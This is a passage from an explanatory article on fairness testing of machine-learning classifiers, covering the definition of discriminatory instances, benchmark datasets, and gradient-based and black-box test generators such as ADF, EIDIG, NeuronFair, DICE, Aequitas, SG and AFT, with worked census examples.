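# Gradient-based and black-box generation of fairness test cases, and how realistic the results are

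## What a fairness test case is

Fairness testing is software testing that looks for discrimination in programs that make decisions about people. The program is usually a model trained on past data that takes a record describing a person and returns a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. A fairness test case is a pair of records that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, that should not affect the decision. If the model returns different decisions for the two records, the test has exposed a fault. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 papers and found that 89% of publications on the subject had appeared since 2019.

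Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, give an example from a neural network that predicts whether an American adult earns more than $50,000 a year. One record for this network consists of 13 numbers:

4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39

The ninth number is the person's sex, with 1 for male and 0 for female. The twelfth is weekly working hours, and the last is native country. Changing the ninth number from 1 to 0, with the other twelve unchanged, switches the network's prediction. The record and its altered version form a test pair. No such person appears in the data. A search program made the record by altering a real one, for which the network's prediction was the same for both sexes.

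### The definition and the check

Write a record as x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each xᵢ is one of the values that attribute i can take, and let I be the set of all records that those values can form. Let D be the model. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, which is standard in the field, x is a discriminatory instance of D if I contains another record x′ such that:

- x and x′ differ on at least one protected attribute
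- x and x′ are equal on every other attribute
- D(x) ≠ D(x′)

The definition is symmetric, so x′ is a discriminatory instance too. Most software tests need an "oracle", a source of right answers to compare the output with, and for loans or salaries nobody has one for invented applicants. A fairness test compares the two outputs with each other, so it does not need the correct decision for either record. For models that return a number instead of a yes or no, *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) counts a pair as discriminatory when the two outputs differ by more than a threshold set by the user.

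The three conditions do not require x to resemble a real person. Most testers change only the protected attribute, although *Fairness Invariants* (2026) also updates the attributes that depend on it.

A fairness test case tests individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar individuals similarly. Group fairness requires a model to treat whole groups similarly, for example by approving the same share of men and women.

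Testers use a discrimination check to find out whether a record is a discriminatory instance. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*. The tester queries the model on the record, then substitutes every other combination of protected values in turn, querying again each time and stopping at the first decision that differs. With N combinations, the check takes at most N queries, which is two for sex coded with two values. Zhang and colleagues also test text classifiers, where the protected attribute "country" has 160 values, so one check can take 160 queries. Checking several protected attributes together multiplies their numbers of values, which is one reason to test them one at a time. A record that fails the check is certainly a discriminatory instance under this definition, but finding records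 worth checking is hard.

### The benchmark datasets

Nearly all experiments in this field use a handful of public datasets. Testers train a model on one of them and then look for that model's discriminatory instances. The figures below for the first four datasets come mainly from *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), and those for COMPAS from *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025).

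| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Attributes | Usual protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, also called Census Income | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 13 | Sex, race, age |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000, often cut to 600 | 20 | Sex, age |
| Bank Marketing | Whether a client will take out a term deposit | 45,211 | 16 | Age |
| MEPS (Medical Expenditure Panel Survey) | Health care needs | 15,675 | 40 | Sex |
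| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | 6,172 | 13 | Race, sex |

The counts vary slightly between papers. Many experiments train only on the 32,561 records in Adult's training set, and Du and Chen use a version with 45,222 records and 11 attributes. The figure of 600 for German Credit goes back at least to *Fairness Testing* (2017), in which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou sampled 600 of the 1,000 records so that good and bad risks were equally common. They also point out that German Credit stores sex and marital status as a single attribute, so a tester who changes "sex" may be changing both.

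Testers often store every attribute as an integer code. They sort numerical attributes such as age or working hours into bins and number the bins, and they number the categories of attributes such as occupation or country. The order of the codes is meaningful for working hours but not for countries, since country 39 is just the one listed after country 38. A program that adds 1 to a code ignores this difference.

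### Why testers cannot try everything

In principle, a tester could run the check on every possible record. Du and Chen calculated the number of possible records for eight datasets. The smallest is 9.2 million, for a dataset on law school students. Adult has 4.81 billion, about 100,000 for every real record, and the largest dataset, KDD, has 4.13 × 10¹⁵.

How long exhaustive testing takes depends on the model's speed. At a million queries a second, a tester would finish the law school records in nine seconds and Adult in 80 minutes, but KDD would take about 130 years. If the model sits behind a service that answers ten queries a second, Adult alone would take 15 years. Finer bins or more attributes would increase all of these times. Exhaustive testing is therefore impractical for most realistic models, though it is feasible for some small benchmarks.

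*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) presents BoxQTE, a method for tree ensembles, which are models that combine many decision trees. BoxQTE captures the whole set of counterexamples without trying records one by one, and can then draw as many as the tester wants. In one difficult case, a credit model with age as the protected attribute, it produced 999,987 discriminatory instances in 31.7 seconds. The best competing test generator found at most 1,930 in an hour.

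For models in general, the first answer was random sampling. Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a program that draws records uniformly at random from a description of the valid inputs and runs the discrimination check on each. It keeps a running proportion p of records whose decision changes. After r records the margin of error is

z · √(p(1 − p) / r)

where z depends on the confidence the user wants (about 2.58 for 99%). Themis takes a minimum number of samples and then stops as soon as the margin is small enough. The size of the input space does not appear in the formula. For 99% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, 664 random records are enough even in the worst case, whether the space holds nine million records or four quadrillion.

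Themis found faults that group measures had missed. One decision tree, trained on census data by a method meant to prevent discrimination by sex, had a group score of 0.52%, meaning that the shares of men and women with a favourable outcome were almost equal. But changing the sex flipped the decision for 11.27% of the records. The group score was low because the flips nearly cancelled out. If sex had two values and the records were drawn uniformly, about 5.9% of records would get the favourable outcome only when listed as one sex, and about 5.4% only when listed as the other.

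Random sampling works well for estimating a rate but poorly for collecting rare cases. If one record in 100 is discriminatory, 500 random draws will almost certainly include at least one. If only one in 100,000 is, the chance is about 0.5%. Udeshi and colleagues argue that discriminatory instances may well lie in particular regions of the input space, which random tests can easily miss. Almost every later method is therefore designed to steer towards those regions.

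### The decision boundary and the two-phase search

Many models compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the score equals the threshold, and the decision changes from one side to the other. Suppose a loan model's threshold is 0.5 and changing an applicant's sex from male to female lowers the score by 0.03. An applicant with a score of 0.90 drops to 0.87 and still gets the loan, while one with a score of 0.51 drops to 0.48 and is refused. Changing the protected attribute can flip a decision only if it shifts the score by at least the score's distance from the threshold, so records near the boundary are the most likely to flip.

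The search has to end with the two records of a pair on opposite sides of the boundary, so getting near the boundary is not enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the two records have almost the same score, pushing one over the boundary tends to push the other over too.

Udeshi and colleagues introduced the two-phase scheme that most later testers follow, in a program called Aequitas. In the global phase, the program searches the whole input space for discriminatory instances. In the local phase, it makes small changes to the unprotected attributes of each instance it has found and checks whether the results are also discriminatory. More instances are likely to be nearby because a reasonably robust model's output rarely changes much when its input changes a little. If the model classifies a man and an otherwise identical woman differently, it will probably still do so if both work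 one more hour.

A search starts from a record called its seed. Aequitas draws its starting records at random. Agarwal and colleagues sort the training data into clusters and draw from each cluster in turn, so that the search does not stay in one part of the input space. The discriminatory instances found in the global phase become the seeds of the local phase, and seeds differ widely in how often they lead to more such instances. A common set-up has 1,000 records in the global phase and 1,000 attempts around each successful one, for a total of about a million. Counts of discriminatory instances in this literature therefore run into the hundreds of thousands, but many of those instances are close variants of one another rather than separate faults.

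### What the tester can see

The methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. White-box testers can look inside it. For a neural network, this lets them compute the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as each attribute changes. They use the gradient to choose which attributes to alter, and in which direction, to bring a record closer to the boundary.

Black-box testers see only a model's outputs, and different tools need different outputs. Themis needs just the decisions. ExpGA, a program by Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, needs the probabilities behind them. The tester can use these to see whether a change has brought a record closer to flipping, which a yes or no doesn't show. A black-box tester may also have information besides the outputs. Fan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues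 both assume that the tester has the model's training data and the list of attributes with their possible values, which a bank's own audit team would have but a rejected applicant would not.

Some models have no useful gradient. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether age is above 40. As an attribute changes, the forest's output stays flat and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Fan and colleagues could not run a gradient-based tester on random forests or on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Their support vector machines used a smooth kernel, so one could derive a gradient from the formula, and the obstacle there was practical rather than mathematical.

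### What test cases are for

The simplest use of a fairness test case is to show that a fault exists. One test pair is enough, and anyone who can query the model can confirm the fault. Searching the training data is less reliable, because Agarwal and colleagues note that a model can discriminate even when its training data contain no pair that differs only in the protected attribute.

Testers also want to know how common the fault is. Udeshi and colleagues estimate this by drawing 1,000 random records at a time and averaging the share that are discriminatory. The average stabilized after about 400 rounds. The estimate depends on the population the records come from. Xiao and colleagues report one rate for random records and another for records from the original dataset, and only the second is very informative about actual people. Both rates differ from a search program's success rate. Aequitas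 reached a point where up to 70% of the records it generated were discriminatory, but it was searching for such records, so the figure measures the search's performance, not how the model treats applicants.

The remaining use is repair, in which developers add the discriminatory instances to the training data with corrected labels and retrain the model. Repair is the main reason testers want so many instances. Udeshi and colleagues report that retraining cut the share of discriminatory inputs by as much as 94% for some decision trees.

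## Searching with the model's gradients

A neural network is a long formula, so its output has a slope with respect to each number in a record. The gradient is the list of those slopes. If the slope for working hours is positive, a small increase in hours raises the output, and a steeper slope gives a larger rise. Deep learning software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, so the tester does not have to vary the attributes one at a time.

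*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), a program that uses gradients to find discriminatory instances. Most later white-box testers are modified versions of it. ADF is named after adversarial attacks, which change an input slightly to make a network misclassify it. One simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every number in the input a small step in the direction that increases the network's error. ADF takes similar steps but works on two records at once.

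Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy network that has three inputs, x₀, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is the protected attribute. Input x₀ reaches the output y₀ by two routes. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the results gives the slope:

∂y₀/∂x₀ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45

The slope is positive, so ADF raises x₀ by 1. The record [0, 1, 0] becomes [1, 1, 0], and ADF runs the discrimination check on the new record.

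The toy network only multiplies and adds, so each unit of x₀ raises y₀ by exactly 0.45, and switching x₂ shifts y₀ by the same amount whatever the value of x₀. Changing x₀ therefore moves both outputs of a pair together, which can place the threshold between them but cannot widen the gap. Real networks also contain nonlinear activation functions, so both the slopes and the gap vary from record to record. A gradient then predicts the effect of a small change well but that of a whole unit less accurately, which is why ADF computes a new gradient after every step.

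### The global phase

ADF starts from real records, called seeds. It groups the training data into clusters, usually four, using the K-means algorithm. Like Agarwal and colleagues' program, it then draws seeds from each cluster in turn. If a seed is already discriminatory, ADF saves it and moves to the next one. Otherwise, it starts searching from that seed.

ADF first chooses a partner for the seed x. It lists every version of x with a different protected value and picks the version x′ whose output differs most from that of x. There is only one candidate if the protected attribute is sex, and there are eight if it is age sorted into nine bins. A large initial gap between the outputs makes it less likely that both records will cross the decision boundary together.

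ADF then computes two gradients, g for x and g′ for x′. These are gradients of the loss J, which measures how far the network's output is from a given label. Raising the loss for the label that the network currently assigns lowers the network's confidence in that label, which moves the record towards the boundary. For each unprotected attribute a, ADF sets a direction d:

- dₐ = sign(gₐ) if gₐ and g′ₐ have the same sign
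- dₐ = 0 otherwise

ADF adds d to the record, so each chosen attribute goes up or down by one unit. It makes the same change to the partner, so the pair still differs only in the protected attribute. Finally, it clips any value outside its allowed range to the nearest limit.

ADF repeats these steps up to ten times for each seed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who present a black-box tester with a similar workflow in *MAFT*, report that fewer than five steps are usually enough to find a discriminatory instance if there is one near the seed. On the Census data with sex as the protected attribute, ADF's global phase found 334 discriminatory instances in 1,000 attempts.

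The rule about matching signs is hard to justify in the way Zhang and colleagues do. They want to make the two outputs as different as possible, and they argue that the rule helps because the two gradients are equal for the chosen attributes. But slopes can have the same sign without being equal, such as 0.9 and 0.1. To widen the gap quickly, a tester would choose attributes whose slopes have opposite signs, because changing one of these moves one record towards the boundary and the other away from it. ADF does not change those attributes. In practice, it moves both records towards the boundary and relies mainly on the existing gap to separate them.

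One of ADF's two methods for text is closer to the stated aim. It finds the word for which the two gradients differ most and replaces it with a similar word. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on online comments, ADF used the gradients of both records and produced 22% more discriminatory texts than one ordinary adversarial attack and 18% more than another. Both attacks use the gradient of only one record.

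The choice of seeds also matters. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, point out that seeds are drawn at random from each cluster, so few are discriminatory. They train a second model on the same data with the protected values altered, for example relabelling every man as a woman and every woman as a man. Records on which the two models disagree are promising seeds, and the discrimination check confirms which are discriminatory. They then group the confirmed seeds by which attributes contributed most to the prediction, and draw from each group in turn. Testers can use these seeds with ADF or other search programs. Across four programs, the average number of discriminatory instances rose from 1,803 to 3,038.

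### The local phase

When the local phase begins, the two records of a pair already receive different decisions, and the search has to preserve that difference. If a change moves only one of them across the boundary, the decisions become equal and the pair no longer shows discrimination. ADF is therefore more likely to change attributes that have little influence on the output.

It measures the influence of attribute i by its saliency, the sum of the absolute slopes for the two records:

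sᵢ = |gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|

The probability of choosing attribute i is proportional to the reciprocal of its saliency:

pᵢ = (1/sᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/sⱼ)

The sum covers the unprotected attributes, and protected attributes have probability zero. If three attributes have saliencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their reciprocals are 10, 5 and 2.5, so ADF chooses them with probabilities of about 57%, 29% and 14%. It then adds 1 to the chosen attribute or subtracts 1 from it, with equal probability, clips the result and runs the discrimination check.

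ADF's two phases use the gradient in opposite ways. The global phase has to change one record's decision, so it moves in the direction that affects the output. It uses only the signs of the slopes, which means an attribute with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 5. The local phase has to leave both decisions unchanged, so it favours attributes with the smallest slopes. It uses only the sizes of the slopes and picks the direction at random.

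### A census record worked through

Zhang and colleagues trace one record through both phases. The seed comes from the Census data and describes a man:

4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100

The network's prediction is the same for him and for an otherwise identical woman, so the seed is not discriminatory. Sex has two values, so the partner is the same record with the ninth number changed to 0. ADF computes both gradients and obtains this direction:

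0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1

The table shows the seven attributes with a nonzero direction. Zhang and colleagues identify sex, weekly hours and native country; the other names come from the dataset's usual column order.

| Position | Attribute | Seed | Direction | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Type of employer | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Marital status | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
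| 6 | Occupation | 1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | Family relationship | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Sex | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | Weekly hours | 40 | +1 | 41 | 41 |
| 13 | Native country | 100 | −1 | 99 | 39 |

Clipping cancels two of the changes. Marital status cannot go below 0, and sex cannot go above 1. The direction for sex should have been 0, since ADF's algorithm leaves protected attributes out of this step, but clipping hides the slip. Clipping also enlarges one change. The code 100 stands for a missing country, and the 40 real countries have codes from 0 to 39, so a step down from 100 to 99 ends at 39. The result is:

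4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39

Five of the 13 numbers have changed, and a single step has been enough to reach a discriminatory instance.

For the local phase, ADF computes the gradients of the new pair and turns them into probabilities. Weekly hours has a probability of 61% and native country 13%, while no other attribute reaches 8% and sex has zero. These two attributes would account for about three quarters of the attempts from this pair. A difference of one hour is a small step on a long scale, which may be part of the reason for the low saliency of hours. ADF draws hours and the direction −1, so 41 becomes 40:

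4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 39

This record is also discriminatory. It has the same working hours as the seed, so the extra hour added in the global phase was not needed for the result. The two discriminatory instances differ by one hour of work a week, and the tester's total includes both.

### Cheaper and steadier gradients

ADF's local phase computes two gradients for every attempt, so 1,000 attempts for each of 334 starting pairs require 668,000 gradients. *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021) introduced EIDIG, a program that keeps ADF's two phases but has three changes that make the search faster or steadier.

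EIDIG reuses gradient information in the local phase. Each local step is small, so the attribute probabilities hardly change from one attempt to the next. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, EIDIG updates these probabilities every five attempts, which would reduce the 668,000 gradients to about 134,000. In their tests, EIDIG had a slightly lower success rate than ADF, which they attribute to the slightly outdated gradients.

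EIDIG also takes the gradient of the network's output instead of its loss. Let F(x) be the probability that the network gives to its current label for x. The standard loss for that label is J = −log F(x), and its gradient is:

∇J = −∇F / F

F is positive, so each slope of the loss has the opposite sign to the corresponding slope of the output. ADF moves up the slope of the loss and EIDIG moves down the slope of the output, so their first global step is the same for the same pair and label, but EIDIG skips the calculation through the loss.

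The remaining change, momentum, affects the later steps of the global phase. EIDIG keeps a running total m for each record and updates it at every step:

m ← 0.5 × m + ∇F(x)

It then uses the signs of m instead of those of the current gradient. Suppose the slope for an attribute is 0.4 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. The running total at the second step is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is still positive, so the search continues in the same direction, whereas ADF would turn back. Momentum helps the search pass through small dips in the output where it might otherwise go back and forth.

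EIDIG's developers reported that it found 19% more discriminatory instances than the best earlier method and ran more than twice as fast. The speedup is better established than the increase in instances, because Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how many ADF and EIDIG produced.

### Gradients from inside the network

Gradients can become too small to guide a search, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. Many networks turn a raw score into a probability p with a curve whose slope is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Any gradient computed through the output is multiplied by this slope, and each further layer can shrink the gradient more. ADF's global phase uses only the signs of the gradient, so it can still use small gradients, but it cannot move an attribute whose gradient is exactly zero. Zheng, Zhang and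 colleagues (2021) add in *NeuronFair* that small gradients also produce very similar instances.

Their program, NeuronFair, uses gradients from a layer inside the network. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its activation is the number it passes on. NeuronFair takes N real records and flips the protected attribute in each. For every neuron k, it measures the average change in activation:

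zₖ = (1/N) × Σᵢ |fₖ(xᵢ) − fₖ(xᵢ′)|

Here fₖ(x) is the activation of neuron k for record x. A large zₖ means that the neuron reacts strongly to the protected attribute. NeuronFair rescales these values to between 0 and 1, picks the layer whose neurons react most strongly overall, and labels the neurons in that layer with values above a cut-off t as biased. It chooses t so that the share of the layer's neurons above t equals t. Zheng and colleagues observed less discrimination when they set the strongly reacting neurons to zero, which is evidence that these neurons contribute to it.

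The search then maximizes a loss defined on this layer. For one pair it is:

J = −Σₖ mₖ × fₖ(x′) × log fₖ(x)

The switch mₖ is 1 for biased neurons and for a random 5% of the layer's neurons, and 0 for the rest. The loss is large when a neuron is active for x′ but nearly inactive for x, so increasing the loss makes the two records' activations differ more. NeuronFair redraws the random neurons every ten steps in the global phase, which varies the target and leads to more varied instances. The gradient passes only through the layers between the input and the chosen layer, so it is quicker to compute and less likely to vanish.

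NeuronFair also differs from ADF in how it combines the two records' gradients: it adds them and takes the sign of the sum. If the slopes for an attribute are 0.6 and −0.2, NeuronFair moves the attribute up, where ADF would leave it unchanged. In the local phase, NeuronFair favours attributes with small combined slopes, as ADF does, but it can change several at once and follows the gradient's direction instead of a random direction.

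In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues looked at which biased neurons the generated records activated. The network predicted income, and 24 neurons in its second layer counted as biased for sex. NeuronFair's discriminatory instances activated all 24, EIDIG's activated 18 and ADF's 15. Records from failed attempts activated none, which supports the link between these neurons and discrimination. The comparison between programs is weaker evidence, because only NeuronFair's search targets these neurons.

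NeuronFair can also test models that take images, which have no column for sex. To test a face detector, Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sex from the detector's internal features. They then changed the pixels slightly until the classifier's prediction flipped, and treated the original and altered images as a test pair. But the method only guarantees that the prediction changes. A person might see the same face in both images, so such a pair is weaker evidence of sex discrimination than a pair of records with different values for sex.

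### Measuring how much protected information a decision uses

The discrimination check gives only a yes or a no, so two discriminatory instances count equally even if one person's score barely depends on the protected attributes and the other's changes with every combination of sex, race and age. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) presents DICE, a program that measures how strong this dependence is and searches for records where it is strongest.

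For a given record, DICE creates all m versions with different combinations of protected values and collects the network's scores. It sorts the scores into groups so that no two scores in a group differ by more than a tolerance, which was 0.025 in the experiments. Suppose this produces k groups, and group i contains nᵢ versions. DICE can then calculate two measures of the protected information used, both in bits:

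- Shannon entropy: Q₁ = log₂ m − Σᵢ (nᵢ/m) × log₂ nᵢ
- Min-entropy: Q∞ = log₂ k

If all versions receive similar scores, they form one group and both measures are zero. Monjezi and colleagues work through an example with 16 combinations of two sexes, two races and four age groups.

| How the 16 versions are grouped | Shannon entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 16 | 0 | 0 |
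| Four groups of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 1.875 | 2.32 |
| Sixteen groups of 1 | 4 | 4 |

The measures rank the two middle cases differently because Shannon entropy depends on the sizes of the groups, while min-entropy depends only on their number. DICE uses min-entropy, so it ranks five unequal groups as worse than four equal ones. Neither measure uses the decision threshold. Scores of 0.80 and 0.90 fall into different groups even though both lead to a loan at a threshold of 0.5, so both measures can be positive for a record that is not a discriminatory instance.

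In the global phase, DICE tries to increase the number of groups. It picks two versions at random from the largest group, computes their loss gradients and moves the unprotected attributes on which the signs agree. The aim is to split the largest group. To compare records, DICE uses the following objective:

k + (1 − e^(−0.1δ))

Here δ is the greatest distance between groups. The part in brackets is always below 1, so one more group outweighs any increase in distance, and distance only breaks ties.

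DICE enters its local phase when the number of groups or the distance between them has grown. It then uses a general-purpose optimizer to push the highest and lowest groups further apart, taking small steps along the attributes with the smallest gradients. In 15-minute runs, 78% of the records from DICE's local phase were discriminatory, compared with 33% for ADF's. Monjezi and colleagues conjecture that the gradual feedback explains the difference. The optimizer may also have contributed, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

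On the Census data, DICE varied sex, race and age together, which gives 90 combinations. A tolerance of 0.025 allows at most about 40 groups, or 5.3 bits. After an hour, the record with the most groups had about 36, up from about 14 at the start. DICE generated about 230,000 cases in that hour, and about six of them had the highest number of groups, so a developer would know which to examine first. But DICE has to run the network on all 90 versions of each record, whereas a check for sex alone needs only two.

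### What gradient search requires

All four programs need the model's weights and structure. Zheng and colleagues consider this reasonable because software engineers commonly test networks with full access to them. The company that built the model has that access, but an outside auditor often lacks it. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a white-box tool that shows developers discriminatory instances inside their programming environment, where access is not a problem.

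The model must also be differentiable, meaning its output has usable slopes. This rules out random forests and other models whose output changes in jumps.

Each gradient requires a backward pass through the network as well as the usual forward pass. Zhang and colleagues call this lightweight, and it is for their benchmarks. The income network in Zheng and colleagues' experiments had fewer than 4,000 weights, with layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons between its 13 inputs and its single output. For a network with millions of weights, hundreds of thousands of gradients would take considerable computation, and EIDIG's reuse of gradients would matter more.

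Categories stored as integer codes create a different problem. The network treats an occupation code as a quantity, so its output has a slope with respect to occupation. The slope describes a tiny change, such as from 1 to 1.01, but no occupation has the code 1.01. From code 1, ADF uses the sign of the slope to choose between codes 0 and 2, which are the neighbouring entries in the list. The slope at code 1 would not reveal a sharp fall in the score at code 3. If occupation 9 is the one that would expose discrimination, ADF has to move there one code at a time, and the slope may point away from 9. If the codes were reordered and the network retrained, the same person would have different neighbours, and the search could find different instances.

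## Searching with the model's answers alone

A tester without a model's weights can still send the model records and read its outputs. Some models return only decisions, while others also return scores, usually the probabilities behind the decisions. The tester can use these scores to see whether changing a record has moved it towards the decision threshold.

Black-box programs differ in how they choose the next record to try. Most finish by running the discrimination check on the tested model itself. A wrong guess about the model therefore wastes queries or makes the search miss cases, but does not add false discriminatory instances to the results.

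### Learning which changes succeed

Aequitas, the program by Udeshi and colleagues, needs only decisions. It is unrelated to the bias-audit toolkit of the same name. Its global phase draws records at random, so all the guidance comes in the local phase, where Aequitas keeps two probabilities for each unprotected attribute a:

- pₐ, the probability of choosing attribute a, which starts out equal for all attributes
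- qₐ, the probability of lowering the attribute instead of raising it, which starts at 0.5

For each attempt, Aequitas chooses an attribute, lowers or raises it by 1, and runs the discrimination check on the result. It then increases the probability qₐ by a fixed amount if lowering the attribute succeeded or raising it failed, and decreases qₐ by the same amount otherwise. After any success, it also increases the probability pₐ and rescales all the p values so that they add up to 1.

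Suppose there are ten unprotected attributes, so each starts with p = 0.1, and both fixed amounts are 0.05. Aequitas lowers weekly hours by 1 and the result is discriminatory. For hours, q rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and p rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The p values now sum to 1.05, so after rescaling, hours has a probability of 14.3% and each other attribute has 9.5%.

This is the fully directed version of Aequitas, which Fan and colleagues describe as the best of three. The semi-directed version updates only the directions, and the random version updates nothing.

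An attribute's probability rises when changing it leaves the discrimination in place, which usually means that the attribute has little influence on the decision. Aequitas therefore learns by trial and error roughly what ADF's local phase calculates from the gradient. But ADF calculates new probabilities for each pair, while Aequitas uses one set for all the starting records in a run. Lowering hours may work near one record and fail near another, and the shared probabilities don't distinguish the two cases. They also favour attributes that succeed early, because those attributes get more attempts and so more chances to succeed again.

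Aequitas applies each change to the result of the previous one, even if that result was not discriminatory. Over hundreds of attempts, the record can drift far from its starting point. The direction rule partly corrects this, because when lowering an attribute fails, Aequitas becomes more likely to raise it.

The main weakness of Aequitas is its random global phase, which finds plenty of starting points only when discriminatory instances are common. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 63% of the records that Aequitas generated for a random forest trained on the Census data were discriminatory with respect to age. For a support vector machine trained on Bank Marketing, the share was 0.13%, or 41 instances in an hour.

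### Approximating the model with decision trees

Random tests can also waste effort by repeating themselves, since many inputs may take the same route through a program. Software testers avoid this with symbolic execution, which uses the conditions in the program's code to find an input for each route. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with a small program that takes two numbers, x and y. If x + y > 0, the program sets p to x − y, and otherwise it sets p to x + 2y. It returns 1 if p > 0 and 0 if not. For x = 2 and y = 3, the route is:

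x + y > 0 and not (x − y > 0)

The tester reverses the last condition and passes the new list to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver returns x = 3 and y = 2, which take a new route. Reversing the other conditions in turn gives (−2, 1) and (−2, 2), so the four inputs cover all four routes.

A neural network has no readable conditions of this kind, so Agarwal and colleagues build a substitute. Later papers call their program SG, for symbolic generation. It uses LIME, a tool that explains individual predictions. LIME makes many variations of a record, queries the model on each and fits a simple model to the answers. SG fits a decision tree. The record's route through the tree gives a list of conditions, and each condition has a confidence value. For a loan applicant, the list might be:

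- savings code at most 2 (confidence 0.6)
- weekly hours above 35 (confidence 0.4)
- job code at most 1 (confidence 0.1)

SG reverses conditions in two ways, one of which is an undirected search that explores new parts of the input space. This search reverses a condition whose confidence is at least 0.3, keeps the conditions above it and drops those below. For example, reversing the condition on hours keeps savings at no more than 2, limits hours to at most 35 and allows any job.

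Once SG has found a discriminatory instance, the directed search looks for similar ones. It reverses a condition with a confidence below 0.2 and keeps all the others, which here gives savings of at most 2, hours above 35 and a job code above 1. A low-confidence condition probably has little effect on the decision, so the new record is likely to be discriminatory too. Neither search reverses conditions on protected attributes. The solver then produces a record that satisfies all the conditions in the list, and attributes not in the list can take any value.

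SG tries records from the directed search first, then seeds from the training data, and records from the undirected search last. On German Credit with sex as the protected attribute, it needed two seeds to find a discriminatory instance. The directed search then generated 998 records, of which 597 were discriminatory. On Bank Marketing, SG found one discriminatory instance among 984 seeds, and none of the 16 records that the directed search built from it was discriminatory.

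SG is therefore much better at expanding a known fault than at finding the first one. The undirected search was meant to help find first faults, but it contributed little. When Agarwal and colleagues turned off the directed search and gave the undirected search top priority, it produced only seven records on one dataset and four on another, because too few conditions had high enough confidence to be reversed. Starting from real records helped more. With both searches off, 20 of 500 seeds from the census training data were discriminatory, compared with 5 of 500 random records.

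Decisions are enough to fit a classification tree, so SG can in principle work without scores, although LIME's standard software requires probabilities. The quality of the tree matters more than the lack of scores, because the solver guarantees only that the new record satisfies the conditions, not that the model treats it as the tree predicts. LIME also chooses its variations at random, so the same record can produce different trees on different runs.

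SG needs a round of LIME queries, a tree and several calls to the solver for each record. In Fan and colleagues' tests on a neural network trained on census data, it generated about two records a second. On a support vector machine trained on the same data, it generated 1,119 records in an hour, none of which was discriminatory with respect to sex. This may be because the local trees were poor, or because SG lacked a discriminatory seed, which it needs to start the directed search.

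Verification-based testing, another black-box method, fits a decision tree to the whole model rather than to its behavior near one record, then uses a constraint solver to generate test cases from the tree. *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2024) presents AFT, which also approximates the model with decision trees but generates test cases by sampling paths through them.

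The paths in a fitted tree show where the protected attribute might matter. Suppose one path requires a high education code and male sex, and predicts a high income. Another requires a high education code, female sex and at most 50 hours of work, and predicts a low income. A record with a high education code and 40 hours fits either path, depending on its sex. The tree therefore predicts different decisions for the male and female versions, and a tester can check the pair on the real model.

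The home page for the program's code, toda-lab's *AFT*, shows sample output for a model trained on Adult. The first pair is:

8, 2, 0, 14, 4, 3, 4, 2, 0, 1, 40, 61, 19 → class 0

8, 2, 0, 14, 4, 3, 4, 2, 1, 1, 40, 61, 19 → class 1

The ninth number is sex, and the twelfth is weekly hours. The five pairs on the page have hours codes of 61, 10, 15, 15 and 84, and most of the other attributes vary as widely. By contrast, ADF's local phase produced two census records that differed by a single hour. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* reports that AFT also found more instances in an hour on tree ensembles than ExpGA, Themis or SG.

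Any tester that relies on a fitted tree can miss discrimination that the tree does not capture. A tree usually splits on one attribute at a time, so if the model's decision depends on a weighted sum of attributes, the tree needs many splits to approximate the sloping boundary in steps. If sex shifts the model's scores only slightly, a small tree may never split on it, and it then predicts the same decision for any two records that differ only in sex.

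### Genetic search

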